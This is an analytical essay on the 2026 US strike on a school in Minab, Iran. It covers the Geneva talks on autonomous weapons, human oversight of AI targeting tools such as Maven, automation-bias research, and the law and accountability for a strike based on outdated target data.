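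The US delegation explained its position in more detail at the September session. It named three measures it considers always necessary: a responsible chain of command, steps to limit harm to civilians, and an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, including expected civilian deaths. It said that other measures, such as intervening during an attack or deactivating the weapon, are sometimes not feasible. What is feasible also affects how thorough the assessment can be, for example when time is short.

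Singapore and Finland shared the practical worry. Ireland had proposed that people must be able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that an air defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call off the attack. Norway answered that Ireland's wording did not require constant control, only that people be able to apply their judgement at the moments when the law requires it. This seems to deal with most of Singapore's objection, since a crew can decide in advance when to switch an air defence system on, which area it covers and what it may shoot at.

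Several delegations also objected that the law of war does not contain the words "human control". According to Varella, Pakistan replied in March that this was the wrong measure, and that states should ask whether the safeguards they develop can respond to "21st century challenges". The history of the convention supports Pakistan. Member states banned blinding lasers in a 1995 protocol without needing to find the ban in older law first. Belgium's delegate told the closing meeting in March that the convention exists partly to develop the law, and that commanders themselves want a clear framework because they will be held to account when something goes wrong (UN transcript). Pakistan's argument shows that governments are free to write a new safeguard, but they still have to show that it would work.

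In September, Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. If the rule requires only care, a diligent commander has complied with it, "whatever the system was capable of". A person could study the plan conscientiously, launch a weapon that nobody can predict or stop, and still satisfy the rule.

Delegates even argued about word order after the chair changed "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could suggest continuous human supervision. Pakistan feared that "control" without "human" in front of it could include a machine controlling itself. Human Rights Watch had said in January that the exact term mattered less than what it described.

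The American wording would have covered part of what went wrong at Minab. People had the capacity to control the strike, since the Tomahawk flew where they sent it and any senior officer could have taken the building off the list, but they lacked care. Commanders who overrode warnings about old intelligence to save time would struggle to show that they had been careful. But "good faith" would excuse everyone who honestly believed the file was accurate, and most of the people involved may well have believed that.

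### Four requirements, one school

Knowledge of the target and authority to refuse would probably have exposed the error on their own. The other two requirements would have helped less.

A rule requiring someone to look at recent images of the site before approving an attack would very likely have saved the school, because its civilian use was plain to see. Requiring the commander to "know" the target might not have saved it, because the officers could have read the description in the database and thought they did know it. The rule has to require recent information from outside the database.

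US forces had worked roughly like this before. Human Rights Watch says that in recent years they used several intelligence sources and had teams that advised on the civilian surroundings. In April, a group of U.S. senators complained in their *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on Civilian Harm War in Iran* (2026) that Hegseth had reportedly removed civilian-harm specialists from the teams that develop targets. The Pentagon can hardly argue that such checks are unfeasible, because its own staff used to do them.

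The Red Cross has a related proposal to limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, and to exclude objects that are military only because of how someone uses them. Its concern is that a building, unlike a tank, can change hands between the planning and the attack. That happened in Minab, over a much longer period. The rule still might not have protected the school, because planners using the old record could have classed a building on a naval base as military by nature.

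More time would have helped only if someone had used it to look for new evidence. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites a former Defense Intelligence Agency target analyst who said in a Sky documentary that internal rules required analysts to revalidate fully developed targets every three to five years. He said that many records went far longer without a review, and that leaders accepted this despite repeated warnings. The school had been separate from the base for about ten years, long enough for two or three reviews under that rule. Senator Kaine's office noted that the military did revalidate the school after 2019, so the building apparently got reviews that many others did not, and the reviewers repeated the mistake.

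If the CENTCOM staff who expected Maven to flag stale intelligence had understood that it did not, they would have had no reason to be reassured when no flag appeared, and some might have checked the age of the data themselves. They still would not have known which of the many old records failed to show that the site was a school. A traceable recommendation, one that displayed the date and origin of the record behind it, would have given the approving commander a reason to ask questions, but commanders had already overridden warnings of that kind.

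Senior commanders had the authority to remove any target from the list but did not know about the school, while the analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 could only write a note. Kaine asked Hegseth what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns. If the analyst's doubt had automatically blocked any strike on the target until someone resolved it, the school would have been off-limits for more than six years before the war.

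With a freeze of this kind, analysts would sometimes block sound targets, so commanders would need a way to lift the hold. In the rush before a war, they might lift a great many. But each officer who did so would have to overrule a specific doubt about one building under his or her own name, which is much harder than ignoring a general alert that thousands of records are old.

The power to call off the missile in flight, which took up much of the debate in Geneva, would probably have made no difference in Minab, because nobody who had that power had been given a reason to use it.

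### What people do with a machine's advice

All these requirements depend on people using their own judgement once they have the means to. Automation bias is the main reason to doubt that they will. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they overlook something because the machine did not flag it. If the reports about Maven are right, CENTCOM staff may have made both errors, by accepting the school as a recommended target and by taking the absence of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong.

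*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, reports a classic experiment on errors of omission. Students carried out a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without. All of them had instruments that showed everything they needed. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with about 97 per cent for the students without it.

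In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues had people play drone operators. Participants saw a quick series of images, each marked as friend or foe, and then one of the images again without its mark. They had to remember whether it was friend or foe and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave advice, and they could change their minds. The researchers had warned them that the robot could be wrong, and its advice was random. When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their decision in most cases, about two-thirds of the time in the larger of two experiments. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent before the bad advice to about 50 per cent after it.

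Training may help, though perhaps not if it is brief. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with a national security setting and offered them advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Over-reliance appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore move an officer from distrust to over-reliance, so a briefing may not be enough to secure "functional understanding".

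None of these participants was working as a military targeteer at the time, and the tasks were far simpler than reviewing a target file. Someone who has seen an image for less than a second has good reason to welcome a second opinion. Professionals with hours to review a file might do much better. They might also do worse, because a real system is right far more often than Holbrook's robot, and people find it hard to keep checking something that is nearly always right.

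Woodcock and Dorsey expect that the conditions of the Iran war strengthened the bias. There were reportedly about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, 2,000 of them generated by Grok, and the answers came in fluent language through an official interface that hides where the data are from. They argue that people in this position end up approving a list when they should be questioning it. They write that the friction commanders regard as inefficient is often the pause in which somebody has doubts. This convincingly explains how a bad record could survive a review, but there is still no evidence that this happened to the Minab file.

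### Ten wrong targets in a thousand

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a list has 1,000 targets and ten are wrong because each is now a school, a clinic or a block of flats. If careful reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors, they remove eight, and the attackers strike the other two.

Now suppose the same reviewers get a new system with a good record and come to trust its list. They still open every file and sign every form, but they catch only 40 per cent of the errors, so they remove four and the attackers strike the other six. Wrong strikes have tripled, although the list is no worse than before and a person has approved every target.

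A shift from careful to trusting reviewers would be hard to notice, because correct targets would fall only from 99.8 to 99.4 per cent of those left on the list. A reviewer who approved everything unread would still be right 99 times in 100, so reviewers learn from experience to see checking as a waste of time. Over the roughly 13,000 targets of the Iran campaign, the same invented rates would mean 26 wrong strikes with careful reviewers and 78 with trusting ones.

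A second source of data can make up for much of this. Suppose someone also checks every target against recent satellite images and public maps, and this check catches 70 per cent of errors, whether or not the reviewers noticed them.

| Invented case | Errors reviewers catch | Errors left | Errors left after the second source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers, independent source | 8 | 2 | 0.6 |
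| Trusting reviewers, independent source | 4 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Trusting reviewers, source that copies the same database | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The fractions are averages over many such lists. Trusting reviewers who had an independent source let through slightly fewer errors than careful reviewers without one. But the benefit disappears if the second source takes its descriptions from the database that produced the list, because it will then agree with the list every time and make the reviewers more confident for no good reason.

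The second source will also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 990 sound targets, staff will receive about 50 false warnings along with seven real ones, so only about one warning in eight will be correct. Checking them all at half an hour each will take more than 28 hours of work. If staff are in a hurry and dismiss half of the real warnings, trusting reviewers will leave about four wrong targets on the list instead of 1.8.

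The example overstates reviewers' ability to catch some errors, because it gives them the same chance of catching every one. A careful reader will spot coordinates that lie in the sea, but a real building with a plausible description that is ten years out of date looks exactly like a good target on paper. Someone who reads only the file may have almost no chance of catching an error like the one in Minab, however careful they are and however long they take.

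### More AI as the remedy

If the targeting process lacked a fresh check of each building, software could provide one. This is the constructive part of Semafor's argument that humans were to blame, and CENTCOM has acted on the same idea. The Yeshiva World, citing Bloomberg, reported on 22 September that CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike. The system can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian or military. The military has also brought more public information into its targeting and tightened the procedures for updating planned targets before an attack.

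These are the right changes for a case like Minab. A program can compare thousands of old entries with new images in the time an analyst needs for a few, without the lapses in attention that repetitive work causes. It could have flagged the school months earlier, when nobody was under time pressure.

The same software would repeat the fault if it checked the old record against other old records. It might report strong agreement after finding the same label in three linked databases, even if two of the labels were copies of the third. It would also work poorly for places that leave few public traces, such as a village clinic or a warehouse where families have recently taken shelter. The system would have nothing to flag there, and the lack of a warning would be more dangerous than before because staff would now have good reason to expect one.

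Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, according to The Yeshiva World. It can warn a planner that a building looks like a school, but the database entry will still describe a military site until a person changes it. Anyone who uses the database without Maven will get the old description. The analyst's 2019 note failed for much the same reason.

Maven does not remove targets by itself, so a warning saves nobody unless a person acts on it. The improved software gives analysts information but not the authority to hold a target, and a commander can still override the alert to move faster. If the time the software saves is spent producing longer target lists, reviewers will be no better off than they were in February.

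CENTCOM could test the new arrangement without waiting for another war. It could slip a few dozen known schools and clinics, labelled with outdated military descriptions, into practice target lists and count how many reach the final version. It could run the exercise with Maven's warnings on and off, and with a day or an hour for the review. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence could cause another strike like the one in Minab, and the results would show whether they are right.

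## The duty to verify a target, and who answers when it fails

The law of war requires people who plan or order an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. This rule already required a fresh look at the building, which was the check most likely to have saved the school. Most of the lawyers and human rights groups who examined the strike in the first weeks afterward concluded that US forces had broken the rule. Whether the breach was also a war crime is much less settled, because that depends on what particular people knew when they approved the target.

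### Which rules bind the United States

Most of the detailed rules on choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The United States and Iran signed the protocol but never ratified it, so it does not bind them as a treaty. Much of it still binds them as customary law, the rules that states follow because they consider them legally required. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March, treats the protocol's definition of a military target and its rules on precautions as custom.

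The United States is a party to the Geneva Conventions themselves, but they mainly protect people in enemy hands, such as prisoners and civilians under occupation, and contain little about which buildings an army may bomb.

The United States took longer to accept one of the protocol's rules. An attacker who is unsure whether an army is using a school or another normally civilian building must presume that it is not. The Pentagon's law of war manual used to say that customary law included no such presumption, and accepted a version of it only in a 2023 revision.

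### Applying the rules to the school

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. A building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". According to Just Security, the naval base qualified but the school did not. Because the test applies to current circumstances, the school building's past use as a headquarters could not make it a target in 2026.

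Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker who sincerely mistakes a civilian site for a military target has broken the law. One view is that the duty to verify is objective, so an attack on a working school breaks the rule whatever the attacker believed. The United States holds that a commander complies by acting on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful. The two views probably lead to the same answer here, because the belief is hard to call reasonable. It rested on a description about ten years out of date, commercial satellite images contradicted it, and officers had received alerts that their intelligence was old.

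The presumption that a school is civilian applies only if somebody has doubts, so it fits Minab less well than it seems to. Officers who read that the building was part of a base had no reason to think about schools. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 did have doubts, but had no power over the strike list. An alert about old data arguably puts every building in the group in doubt until someone checks it, but the officers who put those sites on the list evidently did not see it that way.

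Proportionality prohibits an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the military advantage. Planners who thought the building was an unoccupied military facility could have expected almost no civilian deaths, so the attack would have passed this test. Planners who knew about the school would have needed a different calculation even for an attack on the base alone, because the school stood so close to the targets inside the compound. In both cases, the estimate of civilian harm depended on how well the planners had checked what was there.

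That makes precautions in attack the central rule. What precautions are feasible depends on the time, staff and conditions. Just Security finds the use of such old data hard to reconcile with the duty to take precautions, because the target was a fixed building, US forces could observe the area freely, and unclassified images showed that the site had become civilian. A defence based on lack of time would also be weak, because the United States chose when to start the war and its own cuts had left CENTCOM short of staff working on civilian harm.

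Human Rights Watch reached the same conclusion on 12 March, the day after The New York Times reported the preliminary finding of the military's inquiry. Its Washington director, Sarah Yager, said the violation "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake" (IR Insider, *Minab School Strike Highlights Growing Scrutiny of Civilian Harm in Modern Warfare*). The International Commission of Jurists (2026) told the UN Human Rights Council that month that the law strictly prohibits failing to take precautions, as well as attacking civilian objects directly.

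Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that the duty to verify a target covers the whole targeting process, including any stage at which people use an AI decision-support system. Planners therefore keep the duty when they use Maven, and cannot treat a target as verified just because Maven ranked it highly. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Marta Bo, a researcher on military technology, argues that if staff fed the system outdated data, their failure to configure it properly would itself breach the duty. She writes that such platforms can flag the age of data and prompt further checks. The Pentagon's target-development platform had such alerts, but Maven reportedly raised none about this site.

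Attackers must also take constant care to spare civilians throughout an operation. Just Security, working from early reports of three hits, asked whether anyone had reassessed the target before the second and third missiles. According to later reconstructions, the whole morning attack lasted about a minute and a half, which would have made reassessment almost impossible. The afternoon wave is a more serious problem for the United States, because by then its forces had had more than an hour to look at the site, and rescuers were searching the rubble next door.

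Iran also had a duty, as far as feasible, to avoid placing military objectives near civilians and to move civilians away from existing ones. Human Rights Watch said that if Iran was using the neighbouring buildings for military purposes, it had put the school at unnecessary risk. Amnesty International called on Iran to move civilians away from such sites. A breach by the defender does not release the attacker from its duty to verify each target.

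### Mistake, negligence and recklessness

The law professor Gabor Rona stressed in March that not every breach of these rules is a crime (Rona 2026, in *The Iranian School Strike*). A state can be responsible for a breach, and owe compensation, even if no individual is guilty. A court can punish a person for a war crime only if that person had a guilty state of mind.

A mistake is reasonable if other commanders might have made it in the same circumstances. The Cipher Brief's *This Is What Happens When the Basic Rules of War Are Ignored* applied this test to an Israeli strike. An officer is negligent if they fail to notice a risk that a careful officer would have seen, and reckless if they are aware of a serious risk and go ahead anyway.

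| State of mind | What the officer would have known in Minab | Likely legal result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable mistake | A proper check had found nothing wrong with the record | No individual guilt, and no breach on the US view |
| Negligence | Nothing about the risk, although a careful officer would have looked | Breach, possible dereliction of duty, no war crime |
| Recklessness | The record might well be wrong and the building civilian | Breach, and a war crime on some readings of the law |
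| Intent | The building was a school | Breach and war crime |

Most of the legal argument is about recklessness. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to attack civilian objects "intentionally", and generally requires intent and knowledge. Just Security concluded in March that an error caused by stale database entries fell well short of this standard, since nobody in the chain appeared to know that the building was a school. Other courts have required less than the Rome Statute does. In the 2003 case of a general who had besieged Sarajevo, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly. Cox (2021) reviewed such case law in *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* and found that recklessness can be enough for a war crime, but only in specific, limited conditions.

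The United States faced this argument before, after one of its aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing 42 staff and patients. The American commander told the Senate that the strike was a mistake. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016) examined whether recklessness could count as "intentionally directing" an attack and called the issue exceedingly complex. *“Mistakes” in War* (2024), a law article, opens with the case and includes making recklessness a basis for legal responsibility among its proposed reforms.

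In the first weeks, the evidence on Minab pointed to negligence. An analysis in Just Security called a case against senior commanders unlikely without evidence that someone had specifically warned them that the target was wrongly classified. The alerts that CNN reported in July were about old data in general, which puts the case close to the line between negligence and recklessness. Kumar (2026) argued in April, in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, that a reckless attack might be criminal even if nobody meant to hit a school.

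A general warning that target records may be out of date is hard to judge, because the risk is small for one strike but large across many. Suppose an officer knows that one in a hundred old records now describes a civilian building, and approves 200 strikes from such records without checking any. Each strike has a 1 per cent chance of hitting a civilian building, but the officer can expect two to do so, and the chance of at least one is about 87 per cent. A defence lawyer would cite the risk for a single strike, while a prosecutor would cite the figures for all 200. The whole group seems the fairer measure, because the officer made a single decision to skip all the checks.

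Bo argues for recklessness on different grounds. She writes that a gross failure to take precautions, though not itself a war crime, can be evidence of what people intended or what risk they accepted. She thinks the failure in Minab was so obvious, and its result so foreseeable, that staff could hardly deny consciously accepting the risk. That inference is reasonable for someone who knew how old the file was, but much weaker for an officer who saw only a finished target with coordinates.

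### What the UN mission found

The UN Human Rights Council set up its fact-finding mission on Iran in 2022 to investigate the crackdown on protesters. Three independent experts lead it, with the Bangladeshi jurist Sara Hossain as chair. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), the investigators interviewed 73 people for their September report and used satellite images, videos, weapons analysis and official Iranian statements. The report also covers Iran's own abuses.

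The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that neither a stray missile nor damage from the attack on the base explained its destruction. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission as saying that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence". The mission found that the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and had acted recklessly. It considered this recklessness enough to make the attack wilful, and identified the crime as launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians.

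The mission found that US forces meant to hit the building, but not that they knew it was a school. Anzalone's summary, that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building", is easy to misread as saying that they knew.

The mission's standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe". Judges at the International Criminal Court apply a test with the same wording when they issue an arrest warrant, but they can convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) reproduces the paragraph containing the finding, in which the mission also noted that the United States had not answered requests for information or fully disclosed the results of its own inquiry.

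Some lawyers who are highly critical of the war still found the mission's reasoning thin. The Opinio Juris post calls the war-crimes analysis unconvincing, although its author has no doubt that the United States, Israel and Iran all committed war crimes in the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case.

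The mission's choice of crime, indiscriminate attack, is one weak point. Lawyers normally call an attack indiscriminate when the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, for example when shelling a whole district. A precise strike on one building looks more like a direct attack on a civilian object. The mission's label can still make sense if firing at a building without establishing what it is counts as failing to aim at a military objective. The label matters because the Rome Statute requires intent for a direct attack on a civilian object and does not list indiscriminate attack as a separate crime. Recklessness is easier to combine with the mission's version, which comes from customary law.

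It is also unclear whose awareness the mission meant, because it attributed the recklessness to "the United States". A criminal court would need a named person who understood the risk, and the alerts reported by CNN are the best public evidence that such people exist. The finding of a breach is therefore well supported, but the finding of a war crime, though plausible, depends on records that the Pentagon has not released.

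The US government rejected the report. A White House spokesperson, Anna Kelly, said that only the Iranian regime had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility because the administration had left the Human Rights Council over what it regards as anti-American rhetoric and antisemitism. The same report accuses the Iranian government of crimes against humanity, which makes it hard to present the mission as friendly to Tehran. Neither reply addressed how US forces had verified the target.

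Earlier American statements did address the strike itself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in March that the United States "would not deliberately target a school", and Trump later said that "nobody did that on purpose". Both may well be right that the strike on the school was not deliberate, but the mission's charge was recklessness.

A fact-finding mission cannot bring criminal cases, as CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) points out, though prosecutors could use its work later. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court. The Security Council could refer the matter to the court, but the United States could veto the referral. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction for the war, but that would also expose its own officials to prosecution.

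Two days before the mission reported, Trumbull (2026) argued in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this body of law is not suited to giving the public quick answers after attacks that kill civilians. Minab supports his argument, because the law judges attackers largely by what they knew, and more than half a year after the strike the attacker still held the evidence of that.

### Does software leave nobody to blame?

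Many critics of military AI fear an "accountability gap", in which software contributes to a decision and no person can fairly be blamed for the result. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a well-known version of this argument in 2007, about autonomous weapons that learn from experience. Applied to a program like Maven, the argument would be that the software made a real difference to the decision, but its users could not foresee or control what it would contribute, so it would be unfair to blame them for it. Since the software cannot bear blame either, nobody could be held responsible.

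The moral part of this argument is sound, and Maven may have made a difference if it did recommend the school. But the argument fails because the error was foreseeable. Anyone who builds a target list from old records can expect some to be wrong, and US officials had known this at least since the Belgrade embassy bombing in 1999. Officers did not need to understand how Claude works to see the danger, and they had received alerts to check the data again.

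The argument also overlooks that people are responsible for what they fail to do, not only for what the software does. An officer who puts a target on the list without the required check is at fault whether the list came from Maven, a spreadsheet or a colleague. The UN mission could therefore find recklessness without settling AI's role. Just Security similarly argues that nobody can delegate the legal responsibility for verification to an algorithm.

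The argument is stronger against a weapon that selects its own targets, because the person who launches it may not know what it will hit. But a person still decides to launch it. Someone who sends drones to a front line with orders to destroy everything, as Kokhanovskyy says happened near Bakhmut, knowingly accepts the risk of killing people the law protects.

Minab does have a different gap in criminal responsibility. The analyst knew that the building had changed, and senior officers knew that the data were old. Together they knew enough to save the school, but a criminal court cannot combine their knowledge to convict one of them. Large organisations had this problem long before AI, but a program that combines many sources into one recommendation adds another place where a doubt can get lost.

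### Proving what someone knew

Even if people are to blame, AI could make it harder to prove. Bo warns that AI targeting systems are notoriously hard to explain, audit and trace, which could seriously hamper investigations into what went wrong. Recklessness is also harder to prove, because it requires the officer to have been aware of the risk. An officer who gets a confident recommendation with no warning attached may sincerely believe that the target is sound. The more people trust the software, the more often their failures will count as negligence rather than recklessness. Because negligence is usually not a war crime, automation bias would then work as a defence.

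This is the best reply to the claim that human responsibility is always clear, but it applies only partly to Minab, where software also produced some of the best evidence against the people involved. The alerts came from a computer system, which can record who received them, when they opened them and what they did next. An old paper file rarely contains that information. Bo suggests keeping more detailed logs of decisions, possibly on a blockchain, which is very hard to alter without leaving a trace.

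Better logs would not help outsiders who are not allowed to read them. So far the main obstacle for outsiders examining the Minab strike has been ordinary secrecy. CENTCOM reportedly restricted access to its own investigators' interviews, which could be published without examining the inside of a language model.

Just Security considers dereliction of duty the most realistic charge because negligence is easier to prove than recklessness. Under Article 92 of the US military's criminal code, a prosecutor has to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it, if only through negligence. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that anyone meant to hit a school, but must tie the failure to a particular person. Article 92 covers only people in uniform, so it could apply to an officer who ignored an alert, but not to a civilian analyst, a Palantir engineer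 or the defence secretary.

Prosecution in US civilian courts is less likely. The federal War Crimes Act covers murder and the intentional infliction of serious injury on civilians, but exempts collateral damage and deaths from a lawful attack. It also gives the secretaries of defence and state a say before any prosecution.

### Discipline, compensation and Congress

Customary law and the Pentagon's own rules require the United States to investigate credible reports of serious violations. Three officials told Reuters that the military's inquiry into Minab was a "15-6", named after the army regulation that governs it. This is an administrative investigation and cannot convict anyone. Commanders can use its findings as a basis for discipline, but the Pentagon has announced no punishments.

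After the Belgrade bombing, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, and the United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. The payments did not depend on a criminal conviction. In the Minab case, Amnesty has asked for a public investigation, prosecutions and reparations, according to JURIST's *Rights group demands accountability for US strike on Iran school*. Compensation seems less likely while the administration has not accepted responsibility.

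Congress has mostly responded with letters. In March, 46 senators, none of them Republicans, asked the administration about its compliance with international law, its list of sites that forces must not strike, and its use of AI. In July, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand led 25 senators in asking for the Pentagon's report and for measures to prevent another such strike. Nobody is required to answer these letters. Committees can compel answers by subpoena, but Republicans controlled the committees throughout 2026.

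The most serious step came on 9 November, when Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth. The fourth article alleges that Hegseth's changes to the Pentagon's civilian-protection systems contributed to the deaths and injuries at the school. The House can impeach by a simple majority, but removing an official takes two-thirds of the Senate. Because impeachment is a political process with a political standard of proof, it can be used against a civilian leader who made policy but never saw the target file.

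Massie told reporters, "There's no fog of war on the first day." That is a good answer to the claim that there was no time to check, because the attacker had picked the day. The article also makes the more cautious claim that the changes contributed to the deaths, rather than caused them. The database entry was wrong years before Hegseth took office, but his cuts removed people whose job was to question such entries. A military inspector general further supported this claim by finding that the armed forces no longer had the people, tools or infrastructure to comply with two federal laws on protecting civilians.

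## How the two cases were used in Geneva, and what governments decided

The diplomats who met in Geneva from 2 to 6 March knew that missiles had hit a school in Minab, but not why. Reports of outdated target data and a possible role for AI came out on 11 March, after the session ended, so the strike can't have influenced that week's talks as an established case of AI error. It became an example in the debate later. The drone attacks near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia became public only in the summer.

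### Who named the school

Peter Asaro was the first person known to have connected the school with AI at the talks. He teaches media studies at The New School in New York and is vice chair of the campaign Stop Killer Robots. He spoke to the news agency AFP on the sidelines of the session on 4 March, and Malay Mail carried the interview on 6 March. Asaro thought the United States and Israel had probably used AI to find targets, because the planning phase seemed short and there were many targets. That was a weak reason, since the two militaries had been preparing their target lists for much longer than it seemed from outside.

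He was more careful about the school itself. He said someone had failed to distinguish it from the base, but asked "who is they?" He wondered how old the data were and whether there had been a database error. He also considered whether the missile had fallen short or a system had classified the school as a threat. His question about the data was a good one, and The New York Times answered it a week later. The strikes were precise, so a missile is unlikely to have fallen short, and no evidence has appeared that any software classified the school as a threat.

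Others in Geneva mentioned the school that week but had no part in the weapons talks. Reuters' *UN experts "deeply disturbed" by child deaths in escalating Middle East conflict* (2026) reported a UN committee's reaction on 4 March. Two days later, a group of UN human rights experts said there was "no excuse for killing girls in a classroom", in a statement published by YubaNet (2026).

There is no public record of a delegation mentioning Minab in the weapons talks. Varella, who reported on the session for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, wrote about the US military's use of Claude in Iran and about "AI-enabled digital dehumanisation" there and in Gaza, but not about the school. The account by Stop Killer Robots also cites AI-assisted strikes on Iran without naming the school. Even Reaching Critical Will's *E-News, March 2026* (2026), which came out after the first reports on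 the targeting data, condemns the war and discusses military AI at length but does not connect the school with either subject. Someone may have raised the strike in the delegations' informal consultations on the Tuesday and Thursday evenings, when campaigners were not present.

Three weeks later, on 27 March, governments debated the strike in a different UN body in Geneva, the Human Rights Council. Delegations from 55 countries spoke in the urgent debate. The summary in the Geneva Centre for Human Rights Advancement and Global Dialogue's *Urgent Debate on "Protection of Children and Educational Institutions"* (2026) does not record anyone mentioning AI. Farida Shaheed, the UN's special rapporteur on education, said that outdated intelligence might have contributed and that the law requires attackers to verify their targets. She also warned of an "accountability gap", meaning that the people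 responsible might go unpunished, not that a machine had made the decision. Mohaddeseh Falahat, who lost two children in the strike, asked the council for a credible and impartial process.

Iran presented the strike as deliberate, not as a computer error. Its foreign minister, Araghchi (2026), told the council that it was a calculated assault, neither an "incident" nor a "miscalculation". He argued that nobody could believe otherwise, because the attackers had the most advanced technology and the most precise data systems. This does not follow, since a precise missile will hit the location its users give it even if that location is wrong. Araghchi was relying on what Asaro had called the "sales pitch" for military AI, the idea that such systems rarely make mistakes. Iran had more reason than any other government to talk about Minab, but an error would have weakened its charge of deliberate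 murder, so it had little reason to use the strike as an argument for rules on AI.

By then other people were making the connection, with varying care. On the day of the council's debate, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) began with the school and said that the strike had drawn new attention to old concerns about AI targeting. It also said that nobody had confirmed any use of AI in planning or carrying out the strike. Two researchers from a Singapore institute who had attended the March session wrote about it three days later in RSIS's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They mentioned the Iran war but not Minab. Their example was LUCAS, a cheap American attack drone that flies itself to a target, which is a poor example of an autonomous weapon if a person chose the target before launch.

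### The argument for a treaty

That week, campaigners had a more convenient example than Minab in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Before the session, the Pentagon had pressed Anthropic to change its terms of use for Claude, which rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, saying the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The government then designated the company a "supply chain risk". A few hours later, its competitor OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Under the reported contract, which Varella quotes, OpenAI's system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This limit is weaker than Anthropic's because the Pentagon can change its own policy.

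The dispute suited the Geneva talks because it was about autonomous weapons, and Anthropic, which made the software, was itself warning that it was unreliable. The Dutch peace organisation PAX, a co-founder of Stop Killer Robots, based its case on the dispute. In PAX's *What role should AI play in decisions about life and death?*, Roos Boer, who was at the session, said the American debate showed that international agreements were "not only urgent, but highly necessary". Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, called Anthropic's standards "a bare minimum of responsible conduct, not cause for celebration". But the limits Anthropic defended did not cover ranking targets for people to approve, which US forces were using Claude to do in Iran.

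The wider argument for a treaty is that AI already shapes who is attacked and is eroding human judgement, that autonomous weapons would erode it further, and that governments therefore need binding rules now. Nobody seems to have made the argument in quite this form in March, but Asaro, PAX and Stop Killer Robots each made parts of it.

The claim that AI already shapes who is attacked is the best supported of the four. Admiral Cooper, the American commander in the Iran war, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools". Chatham House also cites a Ukrainian deputy defence minister who said in 2025 that AI was analysing more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month, identifying targets and putting them on a map. The Minab strike added little to this evidence until September, when Bloomberg's sources said Maven had helped build the first day's target list.

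Shaping a decision is different from making it, as a sceptic can point out. Old maps shaped the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but people still chose the target. Unlike a map, however, a list that ranks a thousand sites by importance influences where people with little time look first, even if they remain free to look elsewhere.

It is harder to show that AI is eroding human judgement. Asaro asked how far the people who authorise attacks review each target. Stop Killer Robots told delegates that the central theme of the talks was how to protect the "quality and substance" of human decisions. The Minab strike supports their concern, because some CENTCOM staff reportedly trusted Maven too much and expected warnings that it did not give. But the false description of the school was years older than Maven's use of Claude, and Hegseth cut the staff who might have questioned it. Human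 judgement failed in Minab, but it is unclear how much of the failure was due to software.

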